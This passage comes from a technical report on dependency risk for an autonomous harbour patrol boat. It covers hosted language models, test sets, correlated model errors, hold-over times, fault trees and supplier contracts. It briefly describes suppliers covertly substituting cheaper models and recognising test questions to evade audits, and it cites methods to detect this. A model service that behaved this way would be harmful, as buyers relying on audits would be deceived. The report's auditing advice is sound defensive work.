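The patrol boat's owner can avoid most of this risk by buying from the model's maker or an authorised cloud. But a vendor whose product contains a language model may have bought access elsewhere. A reseller can also send only some requests to a cheaper model, as *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, points out. One good test result therefore does not show that every request reaches the promised model.

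### Why availability monitoring misses most of this

An availability monitor checks at intervals whether a reply arrives in time. It will detect an outage and, if it runs often enough, overload, but it will miss the silent degradation that a serving bug, a changed instruction or a substituted model can cause. Shelby compares such degradation to "grey failure" in computer networks, where a component keeps running but doesn't work properly, and argues that AI makes it the normal case.

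The Microsoft study shows how incident records can also miss quality faults. Automatic checks detected about 74% of the 156 incidents, but most incidents produced server errors, and only about five involved invalid output from a wrong setting. The study began with incidents that had already been noticed, so it cannot show how many quality faults went undetected.

### What a fixed test set can detect

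A buyer can look for quality faults by sending the model a fixed set of test inputs with known correct answers on a schedule. For the patrol boat, this could be 200 recorded radio messages, each with a route limit that a person has confirmed. The set needs hard messages as well as easy ones. In the reseller study, a small model that apparently stood in for GPT-4o-mini came within two percentage points of it on science questions but fell far behind on competition mathematics.

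Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gets 196 of the 200 messages right when the owner accepts it and 188 a month later, a fall in accuracy from 98% to 94%. Because both runs used the same messages, the owner can check whether chance explains the fall by looking at the messages whose results changed. If the model has not really changed, each of these is as likely to have gone from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The owner can then calculate how often chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

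| Old errors now correct | New errors | Probability of a split this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 9 | 2.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 11 | 5.7% |
| 4 | 12 | 7.7% |

The fall is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the model still gets wrong at least two of the four messages it got wrong before. Otherwise, 200 messages are too few to tell whether the fall is due to chance. An owner who kept only the two percentages could not tell which case applied, so the record should include the result for each message.

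A larger test set would settle the question. If accuracy fell from 98% to 94% on 400 messages, even the least favourable pattern of errors would occur by chance only 0.7% of the time. When planning a test, the owner also needs to know how often it would detect a real fall of this size. If errors affect messages independently in each run, a test on 200 messages would detect the fall about 50% of the time, rising to about 80% with 400 messages and 90% with 550.

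With 200 messages, the smallest drop the owner can establish is 3 percentage points if the model repeats all four old errors, and 4.5 if it corrects them all. The owner should compare these figures with the drop that would matter for safety. An average can also hide the worst errors. Eight missed closures, which could send the boat towards divers, would lower it as much as eight invented ones, which would waste the boat's time.

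Frequent testing produces false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% significance level could produce two or three a year even if the model's performance has not changed, so a single poor result is a reason to repeat the test before drawing conclusions.

### When outputs vary from run to run

The same message can produce different answers on different days even if the model has not changed. Serving software often chooses at random among the likely tokens. The owner can usually turn this off by setting a control called temperature to zero, but some variation remains because the provider processes many customers' requests together, and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different machines.

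The owner should therefore run the set several times at the start to learn how many results normally change between runs. Repetition gives a steadier result for each message, but five runs of 200 messages are less informative than one run of 1,000 different messages.

Intermittent faults are harder to detect. If 16% of requests went to bad servers, as in Anthropic's worst hour, about 32 of the 200 test messages would reach them. If those servers got an extra quarter of their answers wrong, there would be eight new errors, the same fall as in the example. At the earlier rate of 0.8%, only one or two messages would reach a bad server, and the test would almost certainly show nothing. Sending one message every 50 minutes through the week, instead of all 200 at once, gives the owner a better chance of sampling a bad hour.

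Cost can limit how often a buyer tests. A public project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, though that is a small expense for the owner of a safety-critical boat. A buyer can run cheaper checks between full tests. Hourly one-token checks like those in the 189-endpoint study cost about 14 cents a year at that study's prices, against $332 for a set of 100 algebra questions. However, one-token checks need an endpoint that reports probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints on one large gateway reported them.

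*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids that requirement by finding inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the answer. A tiny change in the model changes which one appears, so the buyer only has to watch the first token. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable tests. It detects that the model has changed but not whether the answers are worse, so it is best used to trigger the full test set.

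A dishonest supplier could recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, one of the tactics that *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines. Test messages should therefore look like the boat's normal traffic and use the same account and route. For an open model, the buyer can also compare the service with a genuine copy run on their own computers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test for this comparison that avoids conspicuous patterns of questions.

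### Failure case: a missed closure

Suppose the port closes the north basin while divers dispose of an old unexploded shell, and announces the closure by radio. The model's provider has recently tightened a filter on requests about explosives, so the model returns a refusal. The boat's software searches the reply for a route limit, finds none and still treats the basin as open, so the boat may enter while the divers are in the water.

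The control in the hazard log would not prevent this. A person ashore checks new route limits, which can catch a false closure, but when the model misses a closure, it produces no limit to check.

The operator should see every radio message beside the model's answer, even when that answer is "no limit". The software should treat a refusal, a late reply or an unexpected format as a failure, and keep the boat out of the basins until a person has read the message. A fluent wrong answer would pass those checks, so the boat's safety would depend on the operator noticing that the message and the answer disagree.

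### Products that share a base model

Many AI products consist of a vendor's own software built around another company's model, known as the base model. Two products with different names and vendors may share a base model and therefore fail at the same time. Shelby notes that an individual firm cannot see this shared dependency on its own.

In September 2026, users reported problems with Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini on the same day, according to Protos' *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*. The programming tool Cursor also had problems. Tothemaonline's *Αποκαταστάθηκαν σε μεγάλο βαθμό τα προβλήματα σε ChatGPT, Claude, Grok και Gemini* says Cursor relies on OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces, and mentions shared cloud companies and internet routing as possible causes of the wider outage. Google's status page showed no fault in Gemini, so some users may have blamed the wrong service.

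Before that outage, Chu and colleagues had found no correlation between failures at different providers and suggested using one provider as a backup for another. Their counts cast some doubt on that conclusion. ChatGPT had an outage on 11% of all days, but on 24% of the days when Claude had one. The overlap is only seven days, and part of it may be because both services fail more on weekdays. A second provider is still useful, but, as Notebookcheck (2026) points out, only if the two do not depend on the same infrastructure. The article suggests a smaller model on the user's own hardware as a more dependable backup.

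Shared quality faults are more dangerous than shared outages because two products that make the same mistake appear to confirm each other. Suppose the patrol boat's owner buys a second product to check the first one's reading of radio messages, and both use the same base model. After an update, both read "closed except to tugs" as "closed to tugs". Their answers match, so the check passes. The *Rosco Poplar*'s cross-checks agreed for the same reason, since they used the same faulty receiver.

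The supplier questionnaire may reveal a shared base model, but the owner should also measure how often both products misread the same message. If each product misreads 2% of messages and their errors are independent, both should misread about one message in 2,500. If both misread two of the 200 test messages, the owner should not treat the products as independent checks.

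## Deciding which dependencies are critical

Even a small patrol boat can have dozens of failure cases, and its owner cannot afford a tested backup for every one. The engineers therefore need to identify the critical dependencies. A critical dependency is an external dependency whose loss, error or withdrawal could lead to a hazard, or end a needed capability, before a fallback takes effect. Three tests follow from that definition:

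- The hazard test asks whether a failure case leads to a hazard in the hazard log.
- The time test asks whether the system reaches a safe state before it leaves safe limits.
- The substitution test asks whether anything can take the dependency's place.

Engineers should apply the tests to each failure case separately, because a service that stops harmlessly may still be dangerous when it returns wrong results. A dependency is critical for safety if any of its failure cases leads to a hazard and the system cannot reach a safe state in time. It is critical for service if its failure would stop something the owner has to keep doing and no replacement for the dependency would be available soon enough.

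### Tracing a failure case to a hazard

For the hazard test, the engineers compare each failure case with the hazard log. If a failure case leads to harm that is missing from the log, they should add the hazard before going on.

The result can depend on the conditions. For example, stale ship-traffic data is more dangerous in fog, when the boat's vision model may not detect a ferry in time. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for makers of large aircraft, tells engineers to account for conditions that make a failure worse, including weather. If the boat's operational design domain allows patrols in fog, the engineers should assume fog.

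Human involvement can make a failure look less serious than it is. Nagy and Miller explain that, in US Navy weapons reviews, a function gets a lower criticality rating if a person takes part in it. The lower rating also removes the need for a code check, which would be impractical for a neural network. Designers therefore have a reason to add an approval button even if nobody could use it in time. The FAA allows crew action to reduce a failure's severity only if the crew can detect the problem and respond soon enough, and it does not accept crew action as a replacement for sound design. On the patrol boat, a person checks new route limits, but a missed closure produces no limit to check, so this check cannot lower the rating of a missed closure.

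### Working out the hold-over time

Bloomfield and Rushby describe three ways an error can end: the system recovers without interrupting its service, fails into a safe state, or causes a loss. The time test compares how long the system needs to reach the safe state with its hold-over time, which is how long it stays within safe limits after losing a dependency.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the patrol boat is following a narrow channel and its position error must not exceed 25 metres. The error is 3 metres when the satellite signal disappears. The boat then estimates its position from its heading and speed, and the error grows by 0.1 metres a second. The hold-over time is the remaining 22 metres divided by 0.1 metres a second, or 220 seconds.

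The boat has less time when its position is false, because no alarm sounds when the error begins. Suppose the error grows at the same rate and someone notices it only when the boat is 15 metres off.

| | Signal lost | False position noticed at 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Time left before the boat is 25 m off | 220 s | 100 s |
| Alarm | 5 s | Already noticed |
| Decision | 15 s | 15 s |
| Leaving the channel | 120 s | 120 s |
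| Total time needed | 140 s | 135 s |
| Result | 80 s to spare | 35 s too late |

The boat can therefore survive a loss of signal but not a false position that someone notices this late. The engineers can work backwards to find how early they must detect the error. It grows by 13.5 metres in 135 seconds, so they must detect it by the time the boat is 11.5 metres off. Whoever designs the check must meet that requirement. If the check can be wrong by 4 metres, it should raise the alarm at 7.5 metres.

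These results depend heavily on the drift rate. If the error grows faster than about 0.16 metres a second, the boat no longer has the 140 seconds it needs after a plain loss. That is only about 0.3 knots, so a weak tidal stream that the software does not allow for could use up the whole margin. The engineers should measure drift in the harbour when the tidal stream is strongest. The 15-second decision also assumes that an operator is free. A 90-second wait for one would exceed the 80 seconds to spare.

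Early detection is not always enough. If a false position pulls the boat off course at 0.2 metres a second, the error grows by 27 metres during the response, so the boat leaves its limits even if someone notices immediately. A sudden 200-metre jump in the reported position is worse, because the boat may turn sharply to correct an error that does not exist. At 10 knots, a 30-degree turn would use up the 22 metres in about nine seconds, so the software has to reject the jump before steering by it.

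The check that detects a false position can also fail without anyone noticing, which aviation engineers call a latent failure. FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the rule that the guidance explains, limits catastrophic combinations of two failures when either could stay hidden for more than one flight. One condition is that the hidden failures have a total probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose the boat's check breaks once every ten years on average. If engineers test it once a year, it will be broken about 5% of the time. Weekly tests cut that to about 0.1%, roughly the aviation limit.

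### Finding a substitute

During an outage of the language model, an operator may read the radio messages instead for an hour. After a withdrawal, the key measure is the substitution time, which is how long it takes to replace a supplier or component, including producing the safety evidence again. A substitute that works well during a short outage may be useless after a withdrawal if nobody can staff it for months.

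The table applies all three tests to some of the boat's failure cases. It assumes that the owner needs unbroken patrols and that the boat stays out of the basins whenever the language model fails to answer.

| Failure case (invented example) | Leads to a listed hazard? | Safe state in time? | Substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite signal lost | Yes, grounding | Yes, with 80 s to spare | None that keeps the boat patrolling the channel | Critical for service |
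| Satellite position false | Yes, grounding | Only if a check detects it by 11.5 m | None that keeps the boat patrolling the channel | Critical for safety until that check works |
| Weather feed stops | No, if the boat docks before its last forecast expires | Not needed | Another forecast | Not critical |
| Language model stops | Yes, entering a closed basin | Yes, the boat stays out of the basins | An operator who reads the messages | Not critical |
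| Language model misses a closure | Yes, entering a closed basin | No, nothing triggers the fallback | An operator, but only if they see every message | Critical for safety |

Satellite positioning and the language model are both critical overall, because each has at least one critical failure case. A working check can improve a rating, but the engineers should keep the original rating beside the new one. Otherwise, someone may later remove the check without realising how much depends on it.

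### When two links share a failure

A substitute is much less useful if the same event can disable it too. Suppose the patrol boat's satellite and cellular links are each down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down 0.0025% of the time (0.5% of 0.5%), or about 0.2 hours a year.

But both links pass through the same shore site. Suppose 10% of each link's downtime comes from common-cause failures, such as a power cut there. These failures take out both links 0.05% of the time, or 4.4 hours a year. The remaining failures are independent and overlap for another 0.2 hours, so the total is about 4.6 hours. This is more than twenty times the first estimate, although neither link has become less reliable.

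Engineers call the shared fraction the beta factor. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) suggests that they often set it too low. The researchers reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They recommended beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment type, where an industry handbook had used 5% to 7%.

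| Share of each link's downtime that affects both | Hours a year without either link |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 4.6 |
| 20% | 8.9 |

The study covered valves, detectors and similar equipment, so its percentages may not apply to communications links. Results varied widely between installations, and some had no shared failures for certain types of equipment. The owner should treat the beta factor as a range and look for the particular things the links share.

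A third link through the same shore site would only reduce the total from 4.6 hours to about 4.4, because the shared failures would disable it as well. Moving one of the existing links to a different site would probably help more. The FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show that they are independent. By that standard, the boat's two links count as one while they share the site.

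### When a second model makes the same mistakes

Third-party models can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. A check that compares two models' answers would therefore miss many of their shared errors, and choosing more accurate models may not solve the problem.

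Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together exactly. The models may have seen the answers to some questions in training, which could affect the result.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models. If some questions are hard for all models, they will fail on the same ones even if they share nothing else. This is a good objection to claims about why models agree, but it makes little difference to the boat's safety. If both models misread a crackly radio message, the boat gets a wrong answer whatever the reason. The reason affects the remedy, since asking the port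 to repeat the message would help more than changing suppliers.

### Shelby's matrix

Shelby offers financial firms a way to rank AI dependencies by both importance and ease of replacement. The method rates a dependency's criticality as high or low according to how badly its failure would disrupt an important service, then puts the dependency in one of three classes. A dependency is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier with acceptable effort and delay. It is "degradable" if the service could continue in a reduced form or without AI, for example by using staff or fixed rules. It is "irreducible" if no workable fallback exists.

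| | Substitutable | Degradable | Irreducible |
|---|---|---|---|
| High criticality | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Low criticality | Tier 4 | Not listed | Tier 3 |

Tier 1 dependencies need the most attention. The firm should get assurance from the supplier, have an exit plan and make sure the board is aware of the dependency. For Tier 2, the firm should rehearse its fallback. For Tier 3, it should watch for the dependency spreading into more important services. Ordinary monitoring and change control are enough for Tier 4.

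Shelby gives three examples from finance. The first is a language-model assistant that answers customers' questions. It is highly critical, but a staffed contact centre could take over, so it belongs in Tier 2. If the firm cuts the centre's staff too far, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though the model hasn't changed.

In the second example, a firm has replaced its fixed rules for monitoring transactions with a machine-learning model. If it has scrapped the old rules and has no other method, the model is in Tier 1. The firm could maintain a set of rules as a fallback.

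In the last example, the customer assistant, several internal tools and a document-analysis product all depend on one model supplier. Even if no single use is critical, losing the supplier would affect all of them at once. Shelby does not give this supplier a tier and recommends assessing the firm's total reliance on it. The patrol boat's owner could likewise assess its total reliance on a cloud company that hosts both the route planner and the language model.

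The matrix is useful for starting a discussion because it is quick and makes people consider what they would do without a service. However, it is qualitative, as Shelby acknowledges, so two careful reviewers could disagree about what counts as high criticality or acceptable effort. Shelby suggests a future score based on how much time and effort it would take to replace a service. The hold-over calculation already gives a measurement of this kind for failures that develop over seconds or minutes.

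The table of tiers also leaves out dependencies that are degradable but have low criticality, and the boat's language model could easily be one. If the model stops, an operator reads the radio messages and the patrol continues almost as before. Someone who thinks mainly about continuity of service would probably rank it low, even though a missed closure could send the boat towards divers.

Shelby addresses wrong answers after the ranking, in a step that tells firms to set limits on errors as well as outages and to decide when a degraded model counts as failed. By then, a firm may already have decided that a dependency needs little attention. For a system that can injure people, engineers should apply the hazard test to wrong answers before they assign a tier.

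### Two older methods that lead to the same ranking

Engineers have long used two other methods to find the failures that matter most. One is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), for which the US government issued a procedure in 1949 (Flaig, 2015). Engineers work from the bottom up, listing the ways each component can fail and tracing each failure to its causes and effects. A team that has written failure cases for the boat's external dependencies has already done much of this work.

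To build a fault tree, engineers start with an unwanted event and work down to its possible causes. They join the causes with "or" if any one is enough, and with "and" if all must happen together. For the boat, the top event might be "no link to the shore". This happens if the shore site fails, or if the satellite and cellular links are both down at the same time for separate reasons.

The tree also shows where the 4.6 hours come from. The shore site is down 0.05% of the time, and each link is down another 0.45% of the time for reasons specific to that link. Multiplying the two link figures and adding the shore site gives about 0.052%, or 4.6 hours a year. Even without numbers, the tree shows that the top event happens if the shore site fails or if both links fail. Engineers call each of these combinations a minimal cut set, because it is enough to cause the top event and would not be if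 any failure were removed from it. Cut sets with only one member, such as the shore site, deserve attention first.

FMEA should find the same problem in the row for the shore site, which would list the effect as "both links lost". If the two methods give different lists of single failures, at least one list is incomplete. The FAA warns that FMEA usually covers only the main ways a component can fail. Working down from the hazard can reveal less obvious failures, such as an intermittent short circuit that defeats a monitor. On the boat, an FMEA row that reads "satellite signal lost" could easily leave out the false position.

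### Why multiplied scores mislead

Many teams rank the failures in an FMEA by scoring each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores to get a "risk priority number" of up to 1,000. In Quality Digest, Flaig calls this arithmetic invalid, because the scores show only an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

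Ranking dependencies by severity and likelihood scores from 1 to 5 can put them in the wrong order. Suppose, for example, that each step in severity means ten times as much harm and each step in likelihood means ten times as many failures.

| Failure (invented example) | Severity | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| False position | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Late weather update | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The false position does 1,000 times as much harm each time, while the late update happens 100 times as often, so on average the false position does ten times as much harm. Yet its score is lower. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) calls this "risk inversion" and demonstrates it with a matrix from a US military standard. Adding the scores would put the false position and the late update in the right order, but only because every step on both scales is tenfold.

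Multiplication can also hide large differences. A rare but deadly failure that scores 10, 2 and 3 gets the same product, 60, as a frequent annoyance that scores 2, 10 and 3. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis* lists such duplicates among the method's serious flaws. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, the car industry's newer handbook replaces multiplication with a lookup table based on all three ratings, so a low likelihood cannot cancel out a high severity. The boat's engineers could get much of the same benefit by sorting failure cases by severity first and using the other scores only to break ties.

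### Whether a rare failure can rank low

Engineers disagree about how much a dependency's likelihood of failure should affect its rank, and more accurate calculations would not settle the disagreement. Some give a low rank to a service that almost never fails, because money spent on a backup for it could prevent more harm elsewhere. Others give a high rank to any dependency without a fallback, however rarely it fails. Shelby's approach is closer to the second, because it builds on financial rules that assume systems will fail.

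Aviation uses both approaches. The FAA allows a failure that slightly reduces safety to be fairly common, but one that could kill several people should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. It also requires engineers to assume that any single component can fail during any flight, "regardless of its probability", and such a failure must not be catastrophic. The few exceptions include failures that would be catastrophic only in extremely rare operating or environmental conditions, and failures that any knowledgeable person would agree could not realistically happen. Engineers may not use probability calculations to argue for the second exception. Outside such exceptions, they use likelihood mainly to judge combinations of failures.

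The evidence that a service rarely fails is often weak. If a supplier has had no outages in three years, and outages occur at random at a steady rate, the average could still be as high as one a year at the usual 95% confidence level. The record is also of little use for predicting whether the supplier will withdraw the service, since withdrawal is usually a decision and not a random event. For software, the US military standard MIL-STD-882E, as quoted by LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, warns that historical data cannot establish how likely a function is to fail.

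The stricter approach also has a drawback. If every dependency without a fallback ranks high, a small owner may have a long list and no sensible way to choose between its entries. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the level of tolerable risk as a social and political question, so engineers cannot settle it by calculation alone. Aviation, too, bans single points of failure only for catastrophic outcomes.

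A reasonable compromise is to ignore likelihood when a single failure could kill someone and the system has no effective fallback. The owner should then add a fallback or restrict the operation. For failures that only interrupt service, the owner can sensibly use likelihood to decide what to fix first. If the patrol boat can leave the fairway safely without its links, the owner might accept losing about four hours of patrols a year to failures at the shore site. An undetected false position should still rank high, even if nobody has recorded one in that harbour.

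## Assessing supplier support and maintenance

A safety case rests on tests that engineers ran before a system entered service, but the owner may use that system for decades. During that time, the argument depends on suppliers to fix faults, announce updates, deliver spares and data, and answer questions. Suppose the maker of the patrol boat's satellite receiver stops correcting date faults like the one that set the *Marco Polo*'s clock back to 2004. The evidence that the receiver works then gets weaker every year, even if nothing on the boat changes.

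Support is a form of safety evidence, and the owner has to check that it will last as long as the safety case relies on it. Suppliers often promise support for a much shorter period. An owner with little time should start with the critical dependencies.

### Six questions for a supplier

The questions run from ordinary maintenance to the supplier's departure.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | An answer that falls short |
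|---|---|---|
| Who maintains it, and until when? | A named team and an end date in the contract | "We support all current products" |
| What notice comes before a change or retirement? | A notice period in the contract, and the dates of past notices and changes | A web page that the customer has to watch |
| What evidence comes with an update? | Test results for old and new behaviour, and a list of known faults | A better average score |
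| Who may inspect? | A right of audit that covers subcontractors, or an independent report on this service | A security certificate for the company as a whole |
| What uses does the supplier forbid? | The usage policy, and written confirmation that it allows this use | A salesperson's assurance |
| What happens if the supplier fails, leaves or becomes barred? | An exit plan, a named substitute and an estimate of the substitution time | A promise of "reasonable assistance" |

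A supplier's past conduct is usually better evidence than its promises. The owner can ask for the last five changes to the service and the date customers heard about each. Even an honest supplier may not notice a change and so can't announce it, as happened with Anthropic's serving faults in 2025, so a notice clause doesn't replace the owner's own tests.

Inspection rights need careful reading because an auditor could complete a typical security audit, which examines how a company protects information, without finding out whether the language model reads port radio messages correctly. Small customers rarely get the right to inspect a large model company, but they can still test the model's answers. Customers who can only test should note that limit in the record.

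Uses that the supplier forbids can also cause failures in service. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The patrol boat's owner should ask whether each limit exists only in the contract, in a filter around the model or in the model's training, because a filter or a trained refusal can block an answer during a patrol, while breaking a contractual limit may end the service later.

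### How long support lasts

AI companies retire models far sooner than owners retire boats. In 2025, Anthropic's published policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. The table lists three retirements from that year.

| Model | Time in service | Notice of retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first version | 16 months | About 11 weeks |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a preview | Under 5 months | 3 months |
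| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 version | 12 months | Google's cloud platform listed a date one year after release |

OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 only as a preview, so its short life is not typical. A cloud company that resells a model may also set its own dates. Even so, machines last much longer than these periods. The average car on American roads was nearly 13 years old in 2025. Hospitals commonly keep a scanner for about ten years, and a steel workboat can serve for 25. If each model lasted 16 months, a patrol boat in service for 20 years would need 15 of them, and its owner would have to produce the safety evidence again 14 times.

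The owner should compare the supplier's notice period with the time needed to replace the product. Suppose, with invented figures, that replacing the boat's language model takes 14 weeks, or 98 days: two weeks to agree a contract, four to adapt the software, six to test it and two for a reviewer to approve the result. With 60 days' notice, the boat would have no approved model for 38 days. If patrols run around the clock, people would have to listen to the port radio for those 912 hours. If the supplier withdrew without notice, they would have to listen for 2,352 hours.

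A longer notice period would help only if someone received the notice, recognised that it concerned the boat and started work the same week. If the notice goes to an engineer who left the company last year, the owner may first learn of the retirement when requests start to fail.

Anthropic has also promised to preserve the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. A retired model might therefore be revived later, but the boat needs a model that remains available to call.

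### The European rule on support periods

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets minimum support requirements for many products that contain software or connect to a network. Their makers must deal with security vulnerabilities throughout a support period that reflects how long people can expect to use the product. This period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Makers must tell buyers the month and year in which support ends. They must keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release, or until the support period ends if that is later.

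The act came into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, along with severe security incidents. Most other duties, including the support period, apply from 11 December 2027. A buyer who orders equipment before then may not get the act's protection and should ask for the contract to state when support ends.

For the patrol boat, the act could cover the network router, the chart software and perhaps the camera that contains its own neural network. It is less likely to cover the hosted language model, because it covers remote processing that a product's maker designs, or has designed on its behalf, as part of the product, but generally not a separate online service that the boat's builder connects to the product. The act also excludes products made exclusively for defence and several kinds of equipment that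 other laws govern, including medical devices, type-approved road vehicles and certified marine equipment.

Five years is also only a quarter of a 20-year service life. The duty concerns security, so a maker could comply fully even if its camera became less useful to the vision model for finding dinghies.

### What UK defence policy asks of suppliers

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, has a short chapter on suppliers. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended practice.

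| Paragraph | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | AI from outside needs the same level of confidence as AI built within or for the ministry | Must |
| 199 | Suppliers that deliver directly need to understand the defence setting, including security and policy | "Essential" |
| 200 | Suppliers have to demonstrate competence that matches the product's use | Must |
| 201 | Suppliers that use third-party software have to argue why it does not undermine confidence | Must |
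| 202 | Someone has to assure and document the origin of all training and test data | Must |
| 203 | Contracts consider support throughout the system's life, including access to data, algorithms and models | Should |
| 204 | Teams assess foreign export controls on data, algorithms and models | Should |
| 135h | Plans cover how to manage obsolete hardware, software and data | A typical planning objective |

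The compulsory paragraphs mainly cover what a team knows when it buys a product, while those about keeping the product usable are recommendations. A project could therefore comply with every compulsory paragraph in the chapter and still have no agreed way to maintain its model in year six.

Other parts of the directive do impose duties after an update. Tests must cover existing behaviour as well as new behaviour, because retraining can make a model lose an ability. If the team makes a substantial change to the system that hosts the AI, such as a new processor or operating system, it must show that performance is still satisfactory. These duties are hard to meet with a hosted model, because the provider can change the model or the system it runs on without notice.

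Paragraph 202 is probably the hardest for a buyer of a large language model to meet, since few model companies document all their training data. The ministry recognises the general difficulty, describing the directive as in many ways an ideal end state and telling teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how they will comply. It warns that teams may have to set up extra assurance work of their own where outside evidence falls short.

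CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the directive's demands for monitoring and continuing assurance have not become concrete contract terms. The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property developed around patents, designs and technical documents, and do not address training data, model weights or configuration files. CSIS adds that a right of access to a model depends on the supplier's cooperation, so it offers no protection if the supplier collapses or refuses.

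The brief is persuasive about standard terms but does not survey individual contracts, some of which may contain stronger clauses. Its most practical proposal for maintenance is to approve routine updates, such as retraining on new data from the same setting, faster than material ones, such as a new model design or a new area of operation. This would save a great deal of work, but it relies on the supplier classifying its own changes correctly. For the patrol boat, the owner could fast-track an update only if the model also passes the full set of 200 radio messages.

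CSIS also wants contracts to fund monitoring and retraining from the start, because an unfunded duty tends to depend on goodwill. Contracts would name who decides whether to retrain and which events prompt that decision, such as falling performance or reports from operators.

### Conditions that pass from supplier to user

Railway engineers have a well-established way of handing maintenance duties to the customer. Under the European signalling standard EN 50129, an equipment supplier's safety case includes "safety-related application conditions", which the user has to meet for the safety argument to stay true, such as testing a relay at set intervals or keeping a cabinet below a certain temperature. The railway then has to show in its own safety case how it meets each condition. If it cannot meet a condition itself, it can pass it to someone who can, such as a maintenance contractor, but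 it must record the transfer.

Car makers face a similar problem because a supplier may design a component before anyone has chosen the car it will go into. The automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down its assumptions about the vehicle, and the car maker has to check that they hold. When the two companies develop something together, an agreement records who does which safety task and what evidence they exchange. The standard also covers instructions for maintenance and repair, so workshops receive the conditions as well as designers.

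Both methods fail when no one is responsible for meeting a condition. The patrol boat's engineers can prevent this by listing each supplier's conditions beside the name of the person who must meet them.

| Supplier's condition (invented example) | Who meets it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the positioning antenna's seal every two years | Dock technician | Dated entry in the maintenance log |
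| Load chart corrections before each patrol | Operations manager | A start-up check that rejects an old chart |
| Have a person review output that could affect safety | Remote operator | Radio messages displayed beside the model's answers, and a staffed rota |

The last condition resembles terms that AI companies commonly write, and it is much vaguer than a railway's. Under it, the customer must review the output, but it does not list which errors to expect or how often. A relay maker can give a test interval because it knows how the relay wears out. The supplier of a general-purpose model does not know that a customer will use it to read port radio messages, so the boat's owner has to find the missing details through testing and record them as conditions for the operators.

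### Adding up service levels

In a service-level agreement, the supplier usually promises that a service will be available for a stated share of the time. The patrol boat has four paid services, counting its two communications links as one because it needs only one at a time. Suppose these services have the following invented availability levels.

| Service | Promised availability | Permitted downtime in a year |
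|---|---|---|
| Communications | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Cloud region for the route planner | 99.9% | 8.8 hours |
| Traffic and weather feed | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |
| Language model | 99.5% | 43.8 hours |

If the boat needs all four services and they fail independently, the chance that all are working is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 98.8%. The boat therefore spends about 105 hours a year with at least one service down. The owner may be surprised by this figure because it isn't in any single contract.

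The total depends on how the outages overlap. If they never coincide, adding them up also gives about 105 hours. If the shorter outages all fall within the longest ones, the total is 43.8 hours, but the boat then loses several services at once, which may be more dangerous. If an operator reads the radio messages when the language model is down, the boat needs only the other three services, and the total falls to about 61 hours.

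These are contractual limits, not forecasts, and actual downtime may be much lower or higher. The longest single outage allowed also depends on the measurement period. A promise of 99.5% availability over a year permits an outage of nearly 44 hours, while the same promise over a 30-day month permits 3.6 hours. Many agreements don't count planned maintenance as downtime, so the owner should add those hours back.

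Annual availability also cannot show whether the boat is safe during an outage. Because the boat's hold-over time without a satellite signal is only 220 seconds, a five-minute outage poses the same immediate problem as a five-hour one.

### Why a refund is not a safety control

When a supplier misses its promised level of service, the usual remedy is a service credit, a reduction in the bill. If the owner pays $300 a month for the language model and the contract returns 10% after a month below that level, a full day's outage would earn the owner $30. The amount depends on the price of the service, not on what the outage put at risk. The credit also arrives after the danger has passed, so it cannot slow the boat down or put an operator at the desk.

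Credits for availability also tend to ignore wrong answers, so the supplier would owe nothing for a missed closure.

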